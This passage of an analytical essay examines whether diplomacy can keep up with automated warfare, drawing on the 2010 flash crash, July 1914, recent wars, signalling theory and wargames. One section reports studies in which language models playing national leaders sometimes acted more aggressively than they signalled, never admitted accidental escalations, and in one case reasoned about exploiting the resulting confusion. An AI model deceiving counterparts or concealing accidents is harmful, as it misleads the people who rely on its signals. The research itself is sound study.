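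The result depends heavily on the assumption that every state responds to every act, including acts aimed at other states. If states respond only to attacks on themselves, each attack draws one reply, and the total changes by a factor of k regardless of the number of states. With k = 0.4, the exchange always dies out. Most strikes probably follow this pattern. Alerts, radar activity and troop movements are closer to the original assumption, because every neighbour can see them and has some reason to respond.

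Blocs also change the answer. If the four states form two pairs and no state responds to its partner, each act draws two replies and the factor falls to 0.8. The factor also falls to 0.8 if one state stops responding, because the other three are then in the three-state case.

The model also leaves out limits on ammunition. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. If each unit of action uses up one drone and a cycle lasts a minute, the four-state exchange uses up 10,000 drones in 42 minutes. After six hours the formula gives a 29-digit number, so something it leaves out would have ended the exchange long before then. Nobody seems to have measured k for automated forces, and it may not stay constant. Commanders might raise it in anger or lower it once they see where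 the exchange is heading.

### Flash war and the flash crash

The argument that a flash war could happen starts with the pressure to match a faster opponent. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this could lead to an arms race in speed, even among militaries that distrust the machines. Each side keeps its software secret, so the rival systems first interact in a crisis. The CNAS report uses "tight coupling", a term from research on industrial accidents, to describe systems in which one failure sets off the next before anyone has time to react. It adds that thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake at once, whereas people tend to make different ones, so the first failure may be large.

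*The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes how escalation could happen without a malfunction. One side's AI puts the chance of an enemy attack at 70% and moves its forces to a defensive posture. The enemy's AI classifies that posture as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate. The example is hypothetical, but it involves an act that everyone nearby can see, and extra states would matter most for such acts in the reaction model.

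Fear could also speed up escalation before any machine has fired. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a nuclear-armed government that expects to lose within hours may give field commanders launch authority in advance or plan to strike first. They also describe a danger that requires at least three parties, in which a state hacks one rival's autonomous weapon and uses it against another, hoping the two rivals will fight each other.

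*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes this scenario furthest. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program their drone fleets to retaliate if red lines are crossed. One crossing triggers a counterattack that crosses another line, and the leaders find it hard to back down because their voters would see it as weakness. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a cascade is likely. But leaders have faced the same domestic pressure in slower wars, and would still face it if the drones were slower.

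Most of these arguments draw on one real event. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the trigger was an investor's program for selling E-Minis, futures contracts that track an index of 500 large companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then rapidly sold them for three. Their selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half the traders mostly traded contracts with each other.

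By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the original program went on selling until 2:51. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), which reproduces text from the regulators, explains that a pause gives people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. The E-Mini price could start to recover without anyone first finding the cause, but many individual shares ran short of buyers from about 2:45. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock that moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNN (2010).

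The cause of the 2010 Flash Crash is still in dispute. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, while researchers have blamed a combination of factors. Investigators with complete electronic records disagreed for years, so belligerents are unlikely to agree in one round of messages on who started an automated exchange of fire.

The crash has large gaps as an analogy for war. One exchange could stop every trader at once, but CNAS points out that war has no arbiter with that power. A battlefield circuit breaker, such as the one the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes, would depend on the belligerents themselves. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Cheap shares attract buyers, who push the price back up, but losses in war can make a government want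 either to stop or to take revenge.

Those differences make war look more dangerous than a stock market, but others make it look less so. A trading order costs almost nothing and arrives in milliseconds, while a drone takes minutes or hours to reach its target and each replacement has to be built. The analogy therefore fits cyber operations and automatic alerts better than bombardment. Scharre himself thinks a war too fast for humans to control is perhaps several decades away.

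### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual historical test of the idea that fighting can move faster than diplomats, because it involved several powers, a new communications technology and military plans that followed a timetable. On 23 July 1914, nearly four weeks after the heir to its throne was assassinated, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. It declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by midnight on 4 August all five of Europe's great powers were at war.

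Diplomacy failed even though armies moved not much faster than diplomats. Mobilisation took days. A telegram between capitals took hours to encode, send, decode and translate, and a considered answer might take most of a day. Each diplomatic exchange therefore took roughly as long as one cycle of military action.

Some historians blame the speed of events anyway. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway plans left statesmen almost no room to manoeuvre once the first army moved. Stephen Kern, in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), thought that diplomats could not cope with the volume and speed of telegraph messages. Several events in the last days before the war fit their view. On the night of 28 to 29 July 1914, the first telegrams between Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II crossed. On 1 August Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain would stay neutral if he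 spared France, and he wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that he could not improvise such a deployment. A German patrol had entered Luxembourg before the order to hold back reached it.

Other historians blame the leaders' choices. Fritz Fischer argued from 1961 that Germany's leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary and knowingly accepted the risk of a European war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), found that the governments understood what mobilisation would lead to and had not lost control to their generals. Austria-Hungary's conduct supports this view. It held back its ultimatum until the French president had left St Petersburg by ship, so that French and Russian leaders could not confer in person. Its army chief wanted to declare war around 12 August, when his troops would be ready. The foreign minister, Leopold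 Berchtold, declared it two weeks earlier, partly to prevent another attempt at mediation.

The evidence for deliberate choice seems stronger for the start of the war, because a government that hurries to prevent mediation has chosen to hurry. Tempo better explains why the late proposals failed. The idea that Austria-Hungary should occupy Belgrade and then stop to negotiate surfaced only on 28 July, and Russia mobilised two days later. The American strategist Thomas Schelling called the advantage of moving first in such a crisis the "premium on haste", and Horowitz and colleagues apply the phrase to automated forces.

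The number of powers mattered as well as speed, and faster telegrams would not have changed their war plans. Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium, so a quarrel in the Balkans drew in western Europe within days. As with the visible acts in the reaction model, one state's mobilisation order also prompted several others.

### Doubts about machine-speed war

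Jon Lindsay makes the main sceptical case in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Parnas argued that programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's weapons and decoys would look like, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. The US Navy, for example, flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

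Parnas's argument is good evidence that automated systems would perform badly in a very fast war, but weaker evidence that governments will not deploy them. The flash-war writers fear that kind of software, which is both fast and unreliable.

Lindsay adds that machine learning works best when what it predicts changes slowly, so if AI made war faster, it would undermine the conditions it needs. He also expects military organisations to need more people as they automate, because somebody has to maintain the data, adapt the software and settle arguments between agencies and allies. He wrote this in 2023. Better models have since weakened the part of his case that rests on AI's lack of common sense, but they do little to help a cabinet that cannot agree on its war aims.

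Making one step of a strike much faster may barely shorten the whole process. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (September 2026) asserts that Maven, the targeting system the US military uses in the Persian Gulf, speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without a loss of judgement, but gives no measurements of either. Even if the claim is true, in a hypothetical strike that takes six hours from detection to impact, including one hour to choose the target, Maven would cut that hour to six minutes and the total from 360 minutes to 306, a reduction of 15%.

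Faster fighting may not speed up the politics either. Lindsay suspects that automated battles could prolong wars. An enemy facing only robots learns little about how much suffering its opponent will accept, so it may attack civilians or drag out the fighting to find out. If he is right, diplomats would have plenty of time, but the wars they dealt with would be worse.

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out both sides of the debate over nuclear risk. Leaders and militaries are likely to be cautious about handing decisions to escalate over to AI, because leaders dislike tying their own hands and militaries want weapons that work. But leaders who fear losing their ability to retaliate may accept more risk. Horowitz concedes there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

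Automation can also give governments more time. Software that sorts satellite and drone data quickly can show leaders that no surprise attack is under way, and a government that is sure of this can wait for a reply. Horowitz and colleagues caution that faster reactions may give one side more time to decide, but the net effect could be harmful if both sides use automation to respond at machine speed.

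### Talks in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 talks between Russia and Ukraine do not show speed defeating diplomacy, though that war is where the effect should be visible if it were already happening. Delegations met in Istanbul on 16 May, 2 June and 23 July. They arranged prisoner exchanges and the return of thousands of bodies, but no general ceasefire. On 1 June, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, an operation that its security service said had taken about 18 months to prepare. The delegations still met the next day as planned and reached their agreement on prisoners and the dead.

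The disagreement that blocked a ceasefire was old and public. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin demanded that Ukraine withdraw from four regions, including areas that Russia had not captured. Ukraine refused, and it wanted guarantees against another invasion. The same two issues held up an American peace plan in November 2025. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi in January and February 2026. They again agreed on a prisoner exchange but did not settle the territorial question. Russia and Ukraine had known each other's positions for more than a year, so they would have learned little from exchanging messages faster.

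In Sudan, the delay in answering a truce proposal looks like a bargaining tactic. On 12 September 2025 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates called for a three-month humanitarian truce. The Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher on 26 October and announced their acceptance on 6 November, 55 days after the proposal. The army, which had just lost the city, refused. Both sides had time to reply, and each side's answer matched its position on the battlefield.

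The war in Gaza offers some evidence that technology can slow diplomacy in a different way, through surveillance. During talks in 2024, mediators sometimes waited days for an answer from Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, who relied on couriers because Israel could trace electronic messages. The speed of Israel's weapons had little to do with the delay. The larger obstacle to a deal was that Hamas wanted a permanent end to the war and a full Israeli withdrawal, while Israel wanted Hamas disarmed. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025 after a few days of talks in Egypt, with the question of disarmament still unsettled.

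None of these cases involved a war in which several highly automated forces reacted to one another and machines decided when to retaliate. But they suggest that disagreement over terms is enough to explain the failures so far.

The recent conflict closest to a fast war with more than two belligerents was the fighting between Israel, Iran and the United States in June 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. As in 1914, a government chose to act before the next round of diplomacy. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day. Donald Trump announced a ceasefire within hours, and Qatar helped secure Iran's agreement.

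The ceasefire nearly collapsed on its first morning. Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the deadline and sent aircraft to retaliate, though Iran denied the accusation. Trump telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, while the planes were in the air. Israel hit one radar site and called off the rest of the attack. The call worked because Netanyahu could still contact the crews and have them turn back.

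## Signals that machines send and misread

On the first morning of the June 2025 ceasefire, Israel reported incoming missiles and had to work out what they meant. If they came from Iran, Iran might have decided to break the truce, or a crew might not yet have heard about it, and each explanation called for a different reply. Belligerents face such questions throughout a war, because they often learn more about each other's intentions from military actions than from diplomats' statements.

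### Bargaining without talking

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies bargain even when they refuse to talk. He called this tacit bargaining: each side acts, watches how the other responds and adjusts. During the Korean War, American bombers largely stayed out of China and Chinese aircraft left American bases in Japan alone, although no agreement required either. Schelling thought such limits last when they are simple and conspicuous, which is why two armies can agree to use no poison gas without talking but could hardly agree to use a limited amount.

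Tacit bargaining works only if an act reveals something about the side that performs it. A costly signal is an act that shows intent credibly because a side without that intent would lose more than it gained by performing it. Suppose A and B dispute a port, and B wants to know whether A would fight for it. Winning the port is worth 0.5 to a determined A and 0.2 to a bluffing A, and B would give way if it saw A move a brigade to the front. If the move costs A 0.3, only a determined A gains from it, so B can believe the signal. If it costs 0.1, a bluffing A gains too, so B learns nothing from seeing it.

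*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs by spending money it won't get back whatever happens next, for example by mobilising reserves. Or it can tie its hands, so that it suffers only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. The American garrison in West Berlin also tied Washington's hands. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers, making it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

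Even an expensive signal can be misread. Robert Jervis showed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit what they see into what they already expect, so a defensive step can look like preparation for an attack. He also found that governments tend to overestimate how centralised and well organised their rivals are, so they mistake a blunder or a local commander's decision for national policy.

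People misread signals without AI too. The U.S. Department of Defense (2014) describes a simulated conflict in which the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrison to keep them safe. The American side took the move as a show of resolve and sent its own ballistic missile submarines to sea. The Chinese side then deployed submarines to the Bohai Sea, intending the Americans to notice, but American intelligence never detected them. The Chinese side also tested a missile that could reach Japan but not the United States, which made the test less threatening to American interests, though the Japanese government would presumably have felt threatened.

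### An order, a rule or a fault

When a warship opens fire, its government may have ordered the attack, its captain may have followed standing rules, or someone may have made a mistake. Automated forces may open fire for the same reasons, but outsiders have more trouble telling which one applies. An engineer may have written the rule months before the crisis, and thousands of weapons may follow it. If a weapon malfunctions, there may be no witness.

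In the port example, suppose B starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be determined or bluffing. A determined A always moves its forces forward, and a bluffing A never orders them to. If A's forces moved only on human orders, B could conclude from the move that A is determined. But if a bluffing A's automated forces would make the same move 40% of the time anyway, because of a standing rule or a fault, seeing it raises B's estimate that A is determined from 50% to only 71%. Automation also makes restraint harder to interpret, since a drone that fails to attack may have received an order to hold fire or may have lost its target.

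A government can try to explain a fault afterwards. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India said it had fired the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. However, the two nuclear-armed rivals were at peace, and a lone missile with no warhead is easier to accept as a mistake than a strike in the middle of a campaign. A government that had fired deliberately would also claim an accident. India's dismissals were more persuasive than its statement because they meant punishing its own officers, but they came more than five months after the incident.

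When a war has more belligerents, more governments interpret each act. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied planning to hit anything there, and Belarus said that jamming had thrown drones off course. Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. Whether or not Russia had planned the incursion, it could learn from the two allies' disagreement.

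If each of five governments has a 90% chance of reading an act correctly and they err independently, the chance that all five read it correctly is 59%. Allies share intelligence, so their errors will tend to coincide, which makes agreement more likely, including agreement on the wrong answer. Even governments that read the same act correctly can use it for different ends. If A pulls its launchers back from B's border to reassure B, C may conclude that A is unwilling to fight and press its own claim.

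### When the target has no crew

The Berlin garrison deterred an attack because Americans would have died in it. A garrison of machines could not put the same pressure on a president to respond. RAND concluded from its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so it is unclear how much an ally would mind the change.

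The best-known real case occurred in the Persian Gulf on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying they might kill about 150 people, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces had chosen not to shoot down an American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people on board. If he was telling the truth, Iran objected forcefully but limited the risk of war by choosing a target without a crew, and the United States also held back because the drone had no crew.

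In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran similar crisis games with different teams and varied whether the aircraft under attack had people on board. Teams responded with more restraint when the aircraft was uncrewed.

The same restraint makes drones attractive targets. Chinese sailors seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it five days later. *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War*, a 2019 article from the maritime security group CIMSEC, predicted many more opportunities for such seizures as the US Navy acquired vessels like the 40-metre Sea Hunter, which had sailed between Hawaii and San Diego without human intervention. The article, which The Maritime Executive also carried, warned that China's navy might find unescorted craft too tempting to leave alone.

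Destroying a drone sends a weak message, but it lets each side object without killing anyone, which is useful in a tense peace. In a long war, where thousands of drones are lost each month, the loss of one conveys nothing. Misunderstanding is most likely between these two extremes, when one side thinks attacks on machines do not matter and the other has begun to take them seriously.

### RAND's wargame

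The wargame in RAND's 2020 study followed roughly that path. China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future East Asia where all of them had deployed many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves.

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised China's commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier had so little modern equipment.

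Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. RAND reports that players changed these settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles tying one's hands, since a commander who has handed over the decision to fire cannot back out at the last moment. But a rival cannot see the setting from outside the ship and has to be told about it or infer it from behaviour. China only watched the exercise, so it either missed the signal or was not impressed by it.

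China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The Americans were baffled and saw no point in the move. A human admiral who sends one ship might be making a token gesture that leaves room for talks, or testing the enemy's reaction. The Americans had no such conventions for interpreting an AI's choice, and the blockade failed both militarily and as a signal.

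China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and it sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their autonomous aircraft. China may have considered these actions fairly safe because nobody had died. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

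China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets around the Senkakus. Missile defences limited the damage, but ships were hit and people died. The fleets withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND attributed the result to the mix of people and machines on each side. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and put machines in harm's way, which gave them more time to think and less reason to retaliate. In China's forces, AI made many of the decisions, and people crewed the submarine that was lost. RAND thought China's mix was much more likely to lead to escalation, but the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article notes that it also gave China the initiative, because Japan and the United States kept having to react.

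That explanation fits the story, but the order that first killed people, to sink the submarine, came from the side where people made the decisions. Machines had helped create the situation in which that order seemed reasonable, but the sinking was not an accident caused by a machine.

A single game can show that a chain of misunderstandings is possible and reveal problems its designers had not considered, such as the puzzling blockade. Researchers cannot tell from one game how likely the chain is, or whether the same players would have escalated without AI. RAND called its study exploratory, whereas War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes "analytic" wargames that researchers build like scientific experiments, controlling variables and repeating the game often enough to test a hypothesis.

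In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial that varied a rival great power's level of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they generally tried to combine several instruments of power. The result counts against the idea that automation by itself makes people behave recklessly, though it is weaker evidence about a crisis in which a machine has already done something that nobody can explain.

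### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Human players can only guess how an AI adviser would behave. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead gave the leaders' roles to three large language models, the technology behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 two-player games and 329 turns.

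The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then publicly signaled its intentions and privately chose an action that did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

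| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
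| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

An action counted as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal. The averages don't show when the mismatches happened. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points, where the options are mostly diplomatic and conventional. Between 200 and 500 points, its action was more aggressive than its signal 70% of the time. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's signals in the early turns would have been misled when the stakes were highest.

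GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. Its opponents believed its signals, but because it reliably signalled and practised restraint, they could escalate safely. Belief in a rival's signals also did not predict peace when models played copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude, each with a reputation for meaning what it said, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 with similar reputations played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

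Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, the median of its highest action in a game was 175 points, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward; with one, it was 900. Payne cautions in a footnote that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the story. This caution deserves more weight, because models may have been responding to the instructions in those scenarios as much as to the deadlines. One deadline scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated would be annihilated and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, the model's regime faced overthrow, and the instructions required it to consider every option.

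In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Some of the higher options are threats, so nobody may have used a weapon in a few of these games. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme but a simulated accident raised the level. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent retreat. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at nuclear levels, which include signalling.

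No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender and included proposing a ceasefire. The models' mildest choice was to return their forces to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

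The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory, and a large enough lead won outright. Otherwise, a game could end only in surrender, mutual strategic nuclear war or at the turn limit. The two sides could not sign an agreement, so a side that made a concession lost territory and could not secure peace in return. Payne's result shows that the models did not make voluntary concessions in a game where conceding put them at a disadvantage. It does not show whether an AI system would trade concessions in a real negotiation over terms.

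### Accidents that nobody admitted

The accidents in Payne's experiment are its most relevant part for wartime diplomacy. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear-signalling level or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. The model learned that the replacement was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

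No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although Payne's prompts offered this as an option to consider. Some tried to exploit the confusion. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might have made it look unpredictable, which could be useful. Opposing models treated accidents as evidence of an aggressive character. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. Jervis found a similar tendency in governments.

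That diagnosis may be too harsh on the receiving side. No action had more than a 15% chance of being accidental, so an opponent that treated every action as deliberate would usually have been right. The side that had the accident has less excuse for staying silent. India admitted its accident in 2022, though in easier circumstances.

In one game, with two turns left before the deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On the next turn it signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, describing it as controlled and limited to military targets, but an accident turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 so often did less than it announced. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, but its signal on the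 decisive turn was accurate.

It is unclear whether Gemini could have used that signal. According to one of Payne's appendices, signals are the only communication within a turn, and opponents must decide whether to trust them before seeing the action. In another, each signal reaches the opponent only on the following turn, together with the action it announced. If the second description is right, signals could build a reputation but always arrived too late to serve as warnings, which would help explain why threats achieved so little.

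Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models might behave differently. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. All of Payne's games had only two players, and he lists crises with more parties as future work.

### Earlier and later tests

A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put eight simulated nations in one world and had a single language model run all of them. Most of the models tested escalated, some started arms races among the nations, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The escalations came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern. The models belong to the GPT-4 generation, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Eight copies of one model are also a poor stand-in for eight governments, which would differ in their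 aims and probably in their software.

Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. In their scenario, a new AI weapon on automatic fire killed Chinese personnel by accident, the kind of event that is hard to interpret, and the players had to recommend a response. The models' recommendations broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

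The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight language models, varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

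GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's games, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in nearly two thirds of the games. The format probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark presents one decision at a time, includes "no escalation" among the answers and keeps no score. Payne's players fought over territory for many turns under rules that rewarded escalation.

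The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which is the most troubling result for anyone trying to read a rival's signals. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a government acted on such advice, part of its behaviour would be random, and its rivals would look for a policy behind the variation.

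The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Still, two belligerents could use the same model in the same situation and get different recommendations, so knowing which model a rival uses would not be enough to predict what the rival will do.

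The benchmark gives further reason to doubt that the models' failure to concede in Payne's games reflects a fixed trait. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. Models that never concede when concessions only lose points may still propose a bargain when the answer format allows one.

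All of these studies face the objection that we can learn little about a state from a language model playing its president. A real leader has to persuade a cabinet, fears for family and country, and can stop to ask the general who fired the missile. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike or less consistent than human officials.

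The objection is right that the experiments don't predict how states will behave, and Payne's nuclear figures should not be treated as a forecast. The experiments are more useful as tests of models that advise decision-makers. Ukraine's SPECTR already drafts options for commanders, and a staff officer given three options by a model will probably not see the ones it left out. If a model in that role never suggests telling the enemy about an accident, the idea may not reach the minister, though nobody has shown how often officials would think of it themselves.

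### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation can also make intentions clearer. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, argue that a nuclear threat becomes more credible when a machine will carry it out, because the leader who made it can no longer back down. They tested this in survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and backs the invasion with nuclear threats. When the threat was automated, respondents tended to find it more credible and to be more willing to give way.

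The paper treats this as a danger, since the same loss of control that makes the threat believable also makes an unintended nuclear war more likely. Respondents in the experiment were told that the system was automated, but in a real crisis a government would have to prove it to an enemy with every reason to suspect a bluff, and could not do so by using the system. Secrecy is another obstacle. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, secret, so for years it could not have deterred anyone.

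A milder version of the same idea is to publish the rules that less dangerous systems follow. Suppose A announces that its patrol drones will follow any ship that comes within ten kilometres and will fire only if fired upon. When a drone starts following one of B's ships, B knows this is routine. If a drone fires first, B knows the shot was not routine and that A has either broken its own rule or lost control of the weapon, and B can ask which.

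Such rules may be worth having even if a rival refuses to adopt them. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop wargame about uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. Participants favoured American safety rules for these craft even without China's agreement (Breaking Defense, 2024). CNAS (2024) identifies advantages both in an agreement between two states, which involves fewer parties and lower costs, and in one among like-minded states, whose example might influence outsiders.

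Published rules have two weaknesses as signals. They show an enemy how far it can go without provoking a response, so it may constantly operate just short of that limit. They also make blaming a software malfunction more convenient for a government that breaks its own rule on purpose. India's missile was believable as an accident partly because India had nothing to gain from it, which belligerents can rarely say about a strike on an enemy.

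An automatic response also lets a third belligerent set two rivals fighting without hacking anyone's weapons. Suppose A announces that its launchers will fire on B within a minute of any drone attack from B's territory. B now has a clear reason not to send drones, but C also knows how to trigger the launchers. C only has to send a drone into A from B's side of the border, because A has committed to firing without checking whose drone it was.

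## Whether AI negotiators could keep pace

If A's launchers can answer a drone attack within a minute, a program could answer B's ceasefire offer within the same minute. This is the main objection to the idea that diplomacy cannot keep up with automated forces. It rests on four premises:

1. Diplomacy is slow because people have to write, compare and answer the offers.
2. Software can do this work as fast as automated forces fight.
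3. Governments will let software accept terms on their behalf.
4. Belligerents fail to settle mainly because they run out of time.

Language models already draft and compare offers in seconds, so the premise about software's speed is the easiest to accept. The premise that time is the main obstacle looks weakest, because disagreement over terms was enough to explain why talks failed in Ukraine and Sudan.

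### Advisers, mediators and negotiators

The objection that AI negotiators could keep pace depends on software with the authority to commit a party, which most AI tools for diplomats lack. An AI adviser translates messages, drafts proposals or predicts the other side's response, and a diplomat decides what to send. An AI mediator collects positions from several parties and proposes terms that any of them can refuse. An AI negotiator bargains for one party, but can commit that party only if someone has authorized it to.

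Suppose the three groups at the port want to stop shooting for six hours so that doctors can reach the wounded. Their delegates need ten days, one for drafting and nine for travelling to the commanders and waiting for them. Even a perfect AI adviser would save only the day of drafting. An AI mediator might save several rounds of offers, but the commanders would still have to answer the last one. Only an AI negotiator already authorized to accept a six-hour halt could cut the ten days to minutes.

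### What faster offers can find

Software is most useful when a good deal exists but nobody has thought of it. Five issues with four options each make 1,024 possible packages, far more than delegates could discuss. With accurate information about what each party wants, a program could score all of them at once and pick out the ones that every party prefers to fighting.

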